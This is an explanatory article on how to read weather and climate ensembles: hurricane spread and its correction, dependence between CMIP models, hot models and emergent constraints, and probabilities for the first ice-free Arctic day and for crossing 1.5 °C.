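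An ensemble can pass these checks and still be unreliable. Dirkson and Buehner cite an example in which the forecasts are too high in one situation, too low in another, and too spread out in a third. When all the forecasts go into one histogram, these faults cancel and the histogram is flat. A similar problem arises if a model makes strong storms too strong and weak storms too weak. Forecasters can look for these faults by making separate histograms for different situations. If they only adjust the spread until the overall figures look right, they can make the forecasts worse.

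### AI ensembles

AI weather models need much less computing to run large ensembles, and some are very well calibrated for ordinary weather. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports a nine-member ensemble of forecasts for 2020 whose ratio of spread to error was within 4% of 1 for every variable from the third day onwards. But good calibration for general weather doesn't guarantee good calibration for a hurricane's strongest winds.

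Chalumeau and colleagues compared hurricane forecasts from 49-member ensembles of two AI models, FGN and GenCast, with those from the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They used 53 tropical cyclones from 2025 that reached hurricane strength. FGN was clearly better than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting where the storms would go, giving a higher probability density to the actual position for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare.

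The rank histograms for wind speed were less encouraging. For forecasts of intermediate length, both AI models had U-shaped histograms, so their spread was too small. The observed wind speed was above every member's forecast especially often, which suggests that the forecast winds were also too weak. ECMWF's ensemble had a dome-shaped histogram, which indicates too much spread. All three histograms were close to flat at long range, but most of the storms had faded by then.

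So a more accurate ensemble can have worse calibration. FGN's lines would probably be the better guide to a storm's path, but someone who took the strongest wind in any of its runs as the worst case would too often underestimate the wind. However, Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the winds against ECMWF's own starting analyses, which are estimates based on observations and a model, and this may favour ECMWF's ensemble somewhat.

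### Correcting the spread

If the same faults keep appearing, forecasters can correct them with a regression. They fit a normal distribution for the outcome of the form

N(a + b·mean, c + d·S²)

to past forecasts and outcomes, where "mean" and S² are the mean and variance of the members. Statisticians call this nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, because the width of the distribution changes from one forecast to the next. The number a removes a constant bias, and b shrinks forecasts that exaggerate or stretches ones that are too timid. The number c is a variance that remains even when all the members agree, so it does much the same job as B², the variance of the shared error. Finally, d determines how much the range widens when the members disagree more.

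The cone and the uncorrected ensemble are roughly the two extremes of this formula. With d = 0, every forecast gets the same width from past errors, as in the cone. With c = 0 and d = 1, the width comes entirely from today's spread, as in the uncorrected ensemble. Fitting c and d to the record by regression gives values between these extremes.

As an invented example, suppose an ensemble's forecasts of peak wind have been 5 knots too low on average, for weak and strong storms alike. That gives a = 5 and b = 1. The forecasters then sort past forecasts by spread. When the standard deviation of the members was 6 knots (S² = 36), the average squared error after removing the bias was 134. When the standard deviation was 12 knots (S² = 144), the average squared error was 296. Squared error rose by 162 as S² rose by 108, so d = 162/108 = 1.5. The remainder is c = 134 − 1.5 × 36 = 80. In practice,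 forecasters would use the same logic but fit all four numbers at once to many forecasts.

Suppose today's ensemble has a mean of 90 knots and a standard deviation of 6, which gives an uncorrected 90% range of 80 to 100 knots. The corrected forecast has a mean of 95 knots and a standard deviation of √134, or 11.6, so its 90% range is 76 to 114 knots. If the past record is a good guide, the uncorrected range would contain the outcome only about 56% of the time. The correction makes an even greater difference for extreme winds, raising the chance of Category 4 winds (at least 113 knots) from about 1 in 16,000 to about 6%.

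The corrected range still varies with the storm. If the standard deviation of the members doubles to 12 knots, the corrected range widens by only about 50%, because part of the error was there even when the members agreed.

The National Hurricane Center explains that its storm surge model starts from the latest official forecast and uses historical forecast errors to create an ensemble of storms, up to 1,000 according to Henson, with different landfall points, speeds, intensities and sizes. The map shows a water level with a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place. The runs differ by about as much as past forecasts have been wrong, so a chart of them would be far easier to defend than a typical spaghetti map. But if the errors are averages over past storms, the ensemble will understate the uncertainty for a storm that is unusually hard to forecast, just as the cone does.

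### The need for a record

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) can build a range from past errors because it makes many forecasts and finds out within days how good they were. Its database of official Atlantic forecast errors goes back to 1970. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, count 347 official Atlantic forecasts in 2024. That count overstates the amount of independent evidence, because forecasts issued a few hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. A fair test of a correction must therefore use storms that were left out entirely when fitting it.

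Extra model runs don't replace a record of past forecast errors. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (Zeba, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to make 7,424 runs for every day of summer 2023, more than 680,000 in total. The runs describe the spread of possible tracks in great detail, but they cover only 34 real storms, each of which took one path.

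Past errors also have to resemble current ones. Official track forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than the five-year average at every lead time, according to the National Hurricane Center, so that year's cone was probably somewhat too wide. Intensity forecasts were worse than their five-year average, so a range based on past errors would have been too narrow for them. Errors are harder to estimate for new models. Local10 News' *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model as leading the field again in 2026, but it has made real-time forecasts for only a few seasons. Forecasters can also test a new model on old storms, provided it wasn't trained on them.

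These problems are manageable when another storm will form within weeks or months, but each test of a method for forecasting the climate thirty years ahead takes thirty years.

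## Global temperature projections: models that share code and assumptions

Climate scientists judge long-range projections mainly by comparing many models with each other and with the past. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised these comparisons for four decades. Modelling groups run its common experiments, such as simulating the last century or a given path of future emissions, and submit their results. Carbon Brief expects more than 30 centres to contribute to the newest round, CMIP7 (*How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). Charts of these runs often show each model as one line rising from the present to 2100.

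Nobody chose the models to represent the range of models that people could build. Pennell and Reichler (2010) report in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* that an earlier round, CMIP3, generally accepted output from any centre willing to take part. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, use 31 models from the sixth round, CMIP6, supplied by 21 centres, nine of which contributed two or three models each. A centre with three models gets three lines on the chart, even if its approach is no more credible than that of a centre with one.

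*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that modelling groups also share literature, data for testing their models, and ideas about how to represent physical processes. This leads to model dependence, which is similarity that comes from common code, data or assumptions. It makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it looks.

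### The mathematics of dependence

Suppose that N models each have an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent models it would be σ²/N. So the average of N dependent models is only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of models. For 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, it is 30/9.7, or about 3. The typical error of the average is 0.57σ, while someone who assumed independence would expect 0.18σ. Adding models hardly helps: 300 of them would be worth 3.3, and no number of models could be worth more than 1/ρ.

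The spread of the models around their own average leaves out the error they share, so the expected variance around that average is σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the typical squared error of a single model and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, this variance is 30% smaller than σ².

Sharing code and assumptions doesn't always make the bundle of lines too narrow to include the real outcome, because the average of the models is usually more accurate than a single model. The table assumes 30 models with normally distributed errors. Its last column is for a range centred on their average, which would have a 90% chance of including the real outcome if the models' spread correctly measured the uncertainty.

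| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of models | Spread variance, as a share of σ² | How often the "90%" range contains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% | Almost always |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 30% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10% | 42% |

The spread of the models is about right when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, as it is if the real climate is statistically like one more model. Each model's error is the difference between that model and the real climate, so any peculiarity of the real climate appears in every model's error, and this alone produces a correlation of 0.5. Shared error of the kind in the earlier formula, S² + B², raises the correlation further. For the five invented models in that example, the correlation is about 0.89, and together they provide as much information as 1.1 independent models.

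When correlations between the models are low, the lines spread widely enough to show the uncertainty, and readers who treat the average as precise are the most likely to be misled. The chart misleads all readers when correlations are high, because the spread is then too narrow.

### How many models there really are

Pennell and Reichler estimated the effective number for 24 CMIP3 models. They compared each model's simulated climate for 1979–1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature, then measured how similar the models' error maps were. Their two methods gave effective numbers of 7.5 and 9, averaged over all the quantities. One more model would have added 1% to 1.5% to the information in the ensemble, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

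The calculation behind these numbers first subtracts the average error map from each model's errors, which removes most of what the models have in common. Without that step, one method gave an effective number of models of only 3 to 4. The lower figure seems more relevant to a forecast, because a forecast still contains the errors that all the models share.

Even an effective number of 3 to 4 may be too high. If all pairs of models have the same correlation ρ, that method's formula reduces to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²). A result of 3 to 4 out of 24 then implies a ρ of about 0.5, for which the formula for the error of the average gives an effective number of about 2. But these correlations are between maps of errors in today's climate. A model can put rain in the wrong place and still get global warming about right, so the maps are only a rough guide to ρ for the temperature in 2050.

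Researchers also study the "genealogy" of models, meaning which ones descend from the same code. In Pennell and Reichler's data, nine pairs of models had very similar errors even after the part common to all the models was removed, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. However, removing related models wouldn't solve the problem, because Pennell and Reichler also found similarities across all the models.

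Near-duplicate models can change a forecast noticeably. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates the chance that warming will exceed 2 °C under a moderate emissions path. The estimate was 72% with 13 selected models and 85% with all 24 available models, which included several variants of the same ones. Using every model therefore cut the estimated chance of staying below 2 °C by about half, from 28% to 15%.

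Related models are hard to count because shared code doesn't guarantee similar results. A model's transient climate response (TCR) is the warming it simulates by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if the concentration rises by 1% a year. Norway's two NorESM2 models grew out of the American CESM2, but Boardman and colleagues list their TCRs as 1.33 and 1.48 °C, against 2.06 °C for CESM2. Annan (2017) argues that climate scientists often mention independence but rarely define it. Without a definition, careful researchers can disagree about whether to count NorESM2 and CESM2 as one model or two.

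### The hot models

Some of the new CMIP6 models warmed much more than expected. Many of these had a high equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. Of the 31 models that Boardman and colleagues use, six have a transient climate response (TCR) above the IPCC's 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C, and none have one below it. Two of the six come from the UK's Met Office.

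There was good evidence that the hottest models were too hot. Many of them simulated past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the CMIP6 average warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years.

The raw average also gave a misleading date for crossing 1.5 °C, around 2025. *Future Global Climate*, by Lee, Marotzke and colleagues in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), puts the central estimate in the early 2030s for all but the highest of the five emissions paths it assesses. It dates a crossing by the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the threshold. Temperatures in 2024 did exceed 1.5 °C, but that was one year with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific.

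Earlier IPCC reports had mostly given each model equal weight, an approach that critics call "model democracy". Carbon Brief explains that this gave a reasonable range largely because the models' climate sensitivities agreed with other evidence. The sensitivities of the CMIP6 models no longer did, and the IPCC changed its method. It averaged the ranges from three published studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit past warming. It then combined the result with a range from an emulator, a simple and fast climate model tuned to the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity.

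Boardman and colleagues give the ranges before and after. The table shows warming around 2090, in °C above the 1850–1900 average, with 90% ranges in brackets. The scenarios run from low emissions (SSP1-2.6) to very high emissions (SSP5-8.5).

| Scenario | Raw CMIP6 models | IPCC assessed range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
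| SSP3-7.0 | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

The lower ends barely moved, but the upper ends fell by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. So the spread of the raw lines was probably too wide at the top, whereas shared error usually makes the spread too narrow. An ensemble of opportunity can be too wide or too narrow because its width depends on which modelling groups took part. The raw figures also depend on which models are selected. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a new emulator, uses a different selection of CMIP6 models, and their median for SSP3-7.0 is 4.3 °C instead of 3.9 °C.

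The IPCC's method worked for global temperature but was hard to repeat for local rainfall or heatwaves, so many researchers kept averaging all the models. The Carbon Brief article proposed two simpler methods. One is to drop every model whose TCR lies outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This removes about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections. But it also discards whatever those models get right about other things, such as future drought in the American Southwest, which is very uncertain but has little to do with climate sensitivity.

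The other method is to organise results by warming instead of by year. Researchers take each model at the time it reaches, say, 2 °C of warming and examine its simulated climate at that point. A hot model reaches 2 °C sooner, so it no longer distorts the answer. Anyone who wants to know when warming will reach 2 °C still needs a separate estimate of the date.

### Narrowing the range with past warming

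The studies behind the IPCC's range rely on a simple idea: models that warmed more in the past tend to warm more in the future. Boardman and colleagues use a version called an emergent constraint. For each model they calculate the warming per decade since about 1980, using 11-year averages to smooth out natural fluctuations. They then fit a straight line across the models,

future warming = k × past warming + constant

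and put the observed past warming into it. The scatter of the models around the line, together with the uncertainty in the observations, gives the prediction interval.

With observations up to 2024, the estimated transient climate response (TCR) is 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. The record heat of 2023 and 2024 made little difference, since the estimate with data up to 2019 was 1.76 °C. For SSP2-4.5, which roughly reflects current policies, the projected warming is 1.9 °C around 2050 (1.4 to 2.5 °C). The near-term range is less convincing because it reaches down to 0.9 °C around 2030, although the world had already warmed by more than 1 °C by 2020. The range probably extends this low because the method predicts the change since 1980 and doesn't start from today's temperature.

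In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that constraints of this kind have been too low. They used a statistical model to remove natural fluctuations from the temperature record and found that these fluctuations reduced warming between 1981 and 2014, a period that earlier studies relied on. They also used satellite measurements, available since 2001, of how much energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and how much it radiates away. Models with a high TCR match the trends in these two flows better. Combining both kinds of evidence, they propose a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C.

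Other evidence supports the same conclusion. CICERO's *Observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* describes a comparison of the satellite data with 37 models, in which those with low sensitivity did worse. *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's energy imbalance* (Douville, 2026) combines temperature and satellite data to estimate when the Earth's rate of heating could start to fall. Even with low emissions, a fall is very unlikely before the early 2040s, more than ten years later than the raw projections suggest.

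But the new range is also uncertain. Before Gyuleva and colleagues removed natural fluctuations, the temperature record since 1981 gave a TCR of 1.2 to 2.2 °C and the satellite data gave 1.8 to 3.0 °C. No model matched both trends, even after they removed the fluctuations. Using temperatures only since 2001 brought the estimates closer together, but chance affects such a short record more. They then took the range where the estimates overlap, but the overlap of two 90% ranges isn't necessarily a 90% range.

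If the two estimates are independent, a standard calculation with best estimates of 2.0 and 2.4 °C gives a range of about 1.8 to 2.6 °C. But both estimates come from the same set of climate models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as 1.3 independent estimates, and the range widens to about 1.7 to 2.7 °C.

The same weakness affects all emergent constraints. If every model has the same fault in how it links past and future warming, the fitted line has that fault too, and the interval around the line doesn't account for it. Gyuleva and colleagues cite evidence of such a fault: models show the eastern Pacific warming more than it has, and this pattern affects how fast the whole planet warms. Tuning, which means adjusting a model to match observations, is also a problem, because a model tuned to the temperature record will match it whether or not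 its future warming is right. According to RealClimate (2021), the developers of at least one high-sensitivity model, CESM2, tuned it to historical trends.

Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, presents the higher estimate as established, but the scientists quoted in the article are more cautious. Gyuleva says the results need confirmation from other sources, and Drew Shindell of Duke University isn't yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test of models. Until researchers settle this, a reasonable range should probably cover both 2026 estimates, from about 1.3 to 2.6 °C. That is nearly as wide as the raw CMIP6 range of 1.3 to 2.8 °C, so the observations have narrowed the uncertainty less than either study suggests.

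### Weighting the models

Dropping models is a crude form of weighting, since each one gets a weight of one or zero. A more gradual method gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²))

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i's simulation and past observations, so the numerator is larger for models that match the observations more closely. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the results of models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The denominator therefore reduces the weight of models whose results are similar to those of others. The researcher chooses a and b, which determine how large a distance has to be before it matters.

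Suppose two identical models project 3 °C of warming, an unrelated one projects 2 °C, and all three fit the past equally well. A simple average gives 2.67 °C. The formula gives each identical model half the weight of the unrelated one, which lowers the average to 2.5 °C, the same as if the two were counted as one model.

*Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) treats the dependence between each pair of models as unknown and estimates it along with the other unknowns. This avoids choosing b by hand but requires estimating many correlations from one historical record.

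Weights can also add false confidence. Suppose that model A is 0.5 units from the observations and model B is 1 unit away. The setting a controls how strictly the weighting penalizes distance, and smaller values are stricter. If a is 1, A gets about twice the weight of B. If a is 0.5, A gets about 20 times the weight. A strict setting can leave most of the weight with a few models, and the weighted range then looks narrow and precise. But part of the difference between A and B may be luck, because natural fluctuations affect both the real record and each model's simulation of it.

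Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of the models of that time predicted significantly better than the whole ensemble. Similarly, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) reports that constraints found in CMIP5 predicted less well in CMIP6. Researchers often test weights by treating one model as if it were reality, weighting the others by how well they match its past, and checking whether the weighted models predict its future. This test is useful, but it is too easy if the models share errors.

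The case for weighting is strongest where past and future have a clear physical connection, as they do for global temperature. In Gyuleva and colleagues' data, the correlation between a model's warming trend since 1981 and its TCR is 0.87. Giving the hottest models the same weight as the others ignores this. The safest compromise is to use mild weights that don't narrow the range much. Charts of weighted lines also need care, because experiments by Zou and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss very faint lines.

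### Uncertainty 5, 20 and 80 years ahead

Uncertainty about future temperature comes mainly from natural variability, differences in how models respond to greenhouse gases, and future emissions. Lee and colleagues say that for single years in the near term, natural variability and model uncertainty matter about equally, and the emissions path matters less. For 2081–2100, uncertainty about climate sensitivity accounts for most of the range within each scenario.

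The table below gives rough shares calculated from the IPCC's assessed ranges. The width of those ranges gives the uncertainty about the climate's response. The calculation assumes that natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.15 °C for a single year and that the four scenarios in the earlier table are equally likely.

| Share of the variance | 2030 | 2050 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variability | 39% | 13% | 2% |
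| Climate response (model differences) | 58% | 50% | 22% |
| Emissions | 3% | 37% | 76% |

About five years ahead, the choice of emissions path hardly matters, and the central estimates for the four scenarios are all 1.5 or 1.6 °C. Twenty years ahead, differences between models matter most, but the emissions path is becoming more important. By 2090, the central estimates range from 1.8 to 4.4 °C, and emissions account for about three-quarters of the variance. Eighty years ahead, that share would probably be somewhat larger.

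These shares are for global temperature. Natural variability matters more for a single region. Lee and colleagues find no discernible difference in near-term rainfall between the scenarios.

A temperature range for a single year is wider than one for a longer average around that year, because it includes natural variability. The IPCC's range for the period around 2030 under SSP2-4.5 is 1.2 to 1.8 °C. With natural variability added, the range for the single year 2030 is about 1.1 to 1.9 °C. By 2090, adding natural variability makes almost no difference to the range.

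### Why each emissions path needs its own range

The table treated the four scenarios as equally likely because the calculation required probabilities, but the IPCC assigns none. A chart that pools all the runs into one band implicitly makes the same assumption or, if more groups ran some scenarios than others, gives those scenarios more weight.

The choice of scenarios can change the band substantially. Pooling the four scenarios with equal weights gives a 90% range for 2090 of roughly 1.5 to 5.0 °C. Leaving out SSP5-8.5 lowers the upper end to about 4.2 °C.

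Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) describes seven new scenarios for the next round of model runs. Groups began the first runs in spring 2026 and expected initial results later in the year. The highest scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.6 °C for SSP5-8.5, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time in four generations* (2026). A pooled band would therefore drop sharply from CMIP6 to CMIP7, and readers could easily conclude that the climate is less sensitive than previously thought. But 3.3 °C is only a central estimate, and IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because of uncertainty in the climate system.

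Pooling also hides the part of the uncertainty that people can influence. The gap between 1.8 and 4.4 °C in 2090 depends mostly on what governments, companies and households do, while the range around each figure reflects what scientists don't know. Someone deciding on climate policy needs to see the two separately.

An engineer designing a sea wall, who can't choose the world's emissions and has to prepare for whatever happens, could reasonably prefer a single range covering all emissions paths. But that range requires giving each path an explicit probability, which other people can then question, rather than counting the lines on a chart.

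An IPCC chart avoids many of these problems. It shows runs from 39 CMIP6 models under SSP2-4.5 alone, with thin lines for the runs, a heavy line for their average and dashed lines for the 5–95% range. Separate shading shows natural variability, estimated from 50 runs of a single model. The chart's main fault is that the dashed lines come from raw model output, including output from the hot models. A better version would replace the dashed lines with the assessed range, widened to cover the higher TCR estimates of 2026, and keep the thin lines so that readers can see which models lie outside it.

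## The first ice-free Arctic day: turning runs into a probability for each year

Estimating when the climate will cross a threshold requires a separate calculation. The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean is a good example because its date differs by many decades between runs, and some of the earliest dates appeared in headlines.

### 366 runs

*The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030* (Heuzé and Jahn, 2024) was the first paper to project that day from the daily output of several models. "Ice-free" here means an ice area of 1 million km² or less. The threshold isn't zero because models keep some thick ice along the coasts of Greenland and Canada after the ice in the open ocean has melted. The smallest daily area in 2023 was 3.39 million km².

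The study kept 11 of 29 CMIP6 models. Each had to have at least one run with a realistic September ice area for 1995–2014 and at least one run that reached its yearly ice minimum on a realistic date. The 11 models supplied 366 runs under five emissions paths.

Some models have far more ice than others, so Heuzé and Jahn measured time from a common ice level instead of using calendar dates. In each run, they counted the years from the last year when the minimum was at or above the 2023 level to the first ice-free day.

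| Years from the 2023 level to the first ice-free day | Runs that have crossed | Share of 366 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 34 | 9.3% |
| 24 | about half | about 50% |

The mean time to the first ice-free day was 29 years, and some runs with low emissions still had ice every day in 2100. Emissions had little to do with how soon the fastest runs reached that day, since the three fastest all followed the second-lowest emissions path. Chance mattered more, because another run of the same model under the same emissions could take up to 58 years longer.

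Heuzé and Jahn then examined the nine fastest runs to learn what could cause such a rapid loss of ice. All nine had a warm last winter and spring, and in six of them storms crossed the Arctic in the final summer. The required drop in area is less than three times the one observed between 2011 and 2012, so such a loss is physically plausible. But they wrote that they were "not suggesting that ice-free conditions will be reached this quickly."

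### One year in the headlines

The press release from Jahn's university, the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder, 2024), opened by saying that the first summer with an ice-free day could come as early as 2027. Many outlets repeated that year. One article was titled *First ice-free day in the Arctic may arrive in 2027* (2024), and Smithsonian Magazine also put 2027 in its headline, although its article gave 9 to 20 years for most models. Counting from 2023, only three of the 366 runs had an ice-free day by 2027, so the probability of one by then was less than 1%.

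"Could" and "as early as" make these headlines defensible, and the emphasis was already in the paper's own title, which includes "before 2030". Planners also need to know about unlikely events with large consequences. But a reader who remembers one number from the story will remember 2027. Scientific American's *The Arctic Could Be Functionally Ice-Free in Just a Few Years* quotes Jahn calling this "a very unlikely event" in the text, but not in the headline. High North News' *The First Ice-Free Day in the Arctic Ocean Could Occur Before 2030* gave the full range, from before 2030 to not before 2100.

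Some coverage also got the later dates wrong. More than half of the runs took longer than 20 years to reach an ice-free day, and some never did, but Maktoob Media's *Arctic Ocean may see its 1st ‘ice-free’ day by 2027, study warns* called the event inevitable within two decades, even in the best case. Scientific American's milder claim that the day is "likely" within two decades doesn't fit the median of 24 years either.

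The two decades probably come from the paper's statement that the highest probability is at 7 to 20 years, which refers to the earliest run from each model under each emissions path. Heuzé and Jahn plotted only the earliest and latest runs so that models with many runs wouldn't dominate, but the earliest run in a group is an extreme case, and it tends to be more extreme in a larger group. If 5% of a model's runs are fast, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including a fast one, and a group of forty has an 87% chance. The dates of the earliest runs therefore don't represent the dates of all the runs.

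### The ice since 2023

The Arctic hasn't moved towards an early ice-free day. *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, reports that the ice reached its 2026 minimum extent of 4.60 million km² on 12 September, the same extent as in 2025. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend in the minimum since 2007, though the 2026 minimum is still nearly 15% below that of any year before 2007.

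Extent is larger than area because it counts the whole of every grid cell with more than 15% ice. The average extent in September 2023 was 4.24 million km², and that year's minimum can't have been higher than the September average. So there was clearly more ice at the 2026 minimum than at the 2023 minimum, and the 2026 minimum area was probably above 3.39 million km² too. If so, the countdown restarts from 2026, and even the fastest of the 366 runs would then reach an ice-free day in 2029, not 2027.

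The flat record since 2007 is little reassurance about later decades. In the nine fastest runs, the rapid loss followed 10 to 15 years with little or no trend, much like the real record. Heuzé and Jahn cite research in which a stable decade made a rapid loss 20% more likely than usual. Winter ice extent was also low in 2025 and 2026. Chan and colleagues (2026) studied those two winters, and Chan concluded in a statement from Britain's National Oceanography Centre (NOC, 2026) that the loss of Arctic ice has not stopped.

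### From crossing years to probabilities

To get a probability for each date, a forecaster finds the first year in which each run meets the threshold, and then calculates

share crossed by year y = (runs whose first crossing is in year y or earlier) / (all runs)

Suppose ten runs first cross in 2029, 2033, 2034, 2036, 2036, 2038, 2041, 2044 and 2049, while the tenth hasn't crossed by 2050.

| Year | First crossings in that year | Share crossed by then |
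|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | 10% |
| 2030 | 0 | 10% |
| 2033 | 1 | 20% |
| 2034 | 1 | 30% |
| 2036 | 2 | 50% |
| 2038 | 1 | 60% |
| 2041 | 1 | 70% |
| 2044 | 1 | 80% |
| 2049 | 1 | 90% |
| 2050 | 0 | 90% |

A chart of the last column rises in steps from zero to 90%. The median is 2037, halfway between the fifth and sixth crossings. The most common year is 2036, but only two of the ten runs cross then, so a headline naming it would be wrong four times in five. The median and the most common year can be much further apart than this, as they are in some forecasts of advanced AI. One run in ten crosses by 2030. Leaving out the earliest run and the one that never crosses gives an 80% range of 2033 to 2049, which is a much better short summary than any single year.

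The run that hasn't crossed by 2050 has to stay in the calculation. Without it, the share crossed by 2050 would be 100%, and a chart would show the event as certain. Including the run makes the mean hard to use, because the mean depends on when that run crosses. The mean is 2040 if it crosses in 2060 and 2044 if it crosses in 2100. The median is 2037 in both cases.

Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. With one run in ten crossing by 2030, the true chance could be anything from well under 1% to about 45%. The two crossings in 2036 are probably luck, and the most common year in another ten runs of the same model could easily be 2041. The Arctic study's larger sample allows a much more precise estimate. If its 366 runs were independent draws from one distribution, the nine fast ones would suggest a chance of roughly 1% to 5%.

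*Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019) applies the same method to a statistical model that extends the curved trend in the satellite record and adds random fluctuations. The first crossing years from all the simulations form the distribution. For a threshold of 1 million km² in September average extent, the distribution is centred on 2039, with about a 60% chance that the crossing comes in the 2030s. This is much earlier than most climate models project, but it depends on the decline speeding up. Seven more Septembers have passed since the data in that analysis ended, and the lack of a trend since 2007 makes such an acceleration look less likely.

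### Where the average line crosses

Many charts show the average of the runs as a bold line, and readers tend to look for the year when that line reaches the threshold. That year can be far from the median of the years in which the individual runs first cross it.

The average of many runs can give too late a date for the first ice-free day, partly because averaging removes the fluctuations of individual runs. Suppose the ice area falls by 0.1 million km² a year in every run and the trend reaches the threshold in 2045. Each run also fluctuates independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million km². The average of many such runs crosses the threshold in 2045. But one summer of unusually low ice is enough for a first ice-free day, and about half of the runs have had one by 2041. One in seven has had one by 2037, eight years before the average crosses the threshold.

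Runs that lose their ice slowly can also keep the average above the threshold after most runs have crossed it. If eight of the ten runs have 0.6 million km² of ice each in 2044 and the other two still have 2.7 million, the average is 1.02 million km², just above the threshold. Someone who looked only at the bold line would conclude that the event was still to come, although it had already happened in 80% of the runs. The runs with little ice can't offset the slow ones because area can't fall below zero.

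*Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* reports that the average of 25 models from the previous generation, under very high emissions, didn't fall to 1 million km² of sea ice until 2068. Researchers who dropped the models with a poor record on sea ice found that the rest first crossed that level between the 2040s and the 2060s. So the average crossed late in that range or after it, although part of the difference comes from the choice of models.

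The average line shows when the expected amount of ice will fall below the threshold, which is useful to know but is not the date of the first ice-free day. A shipping company that wants to know what a typical September will be like might prefer the average.

### "In", "by" and "at least once"

Based on the ten runs, the first crossing has a 20% chance of coming in 2036, a 40% chance of coming in 2031–2036, and a 50% chance of coming by the end of 2036. All three figures are correct, and a careless writer could give any of them as the chance for "2036". The chance of at least one ice-free day in 2031–2036 may be higher than 40%, because the run that first crossed in 2029 might have another ice-free day in those years, which would raise the chance to 50%.

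The same distinctions matter for temperature. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate, issues a yearly outlook for the next few years. Its *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update 2026-2035* (2026) combines 250 runs from 13 institutes. It gives a 91% chance that at least one year in 2026–2030 will be more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average, and a 75% chance that the five-year average will be too. The 91% is the share of runs that have at least one such year.

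The 91% is the chance that at least one of the five years exceeds 1.5 °C, though it is easily misread as the chance for each year. WMO's 90% range for each year is 1.3 to 1.9 °C. If that range is roughly normal and centred on 1.6 °C, any one year has about a 70% chance of exceeding 1.5 °C. If the years were independent, a 70% chance in each would give a 99.8% chance of at least one, well above WMO's figure. They aren't independent, because a run that is cool in 2027 is more likely to be cool in 2028 as well. To find the chance of at least one such year, forecasters therefore have to count whole runs rather than combine the separate ranges for each year.

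"By 2030" would be useless for the 1.5 °C threshold, because 2024 had already passed it, at about 1.55 °C. The following year fell back to about 1.43 °C. WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) points out that the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C refers to long-term warming, not single years.

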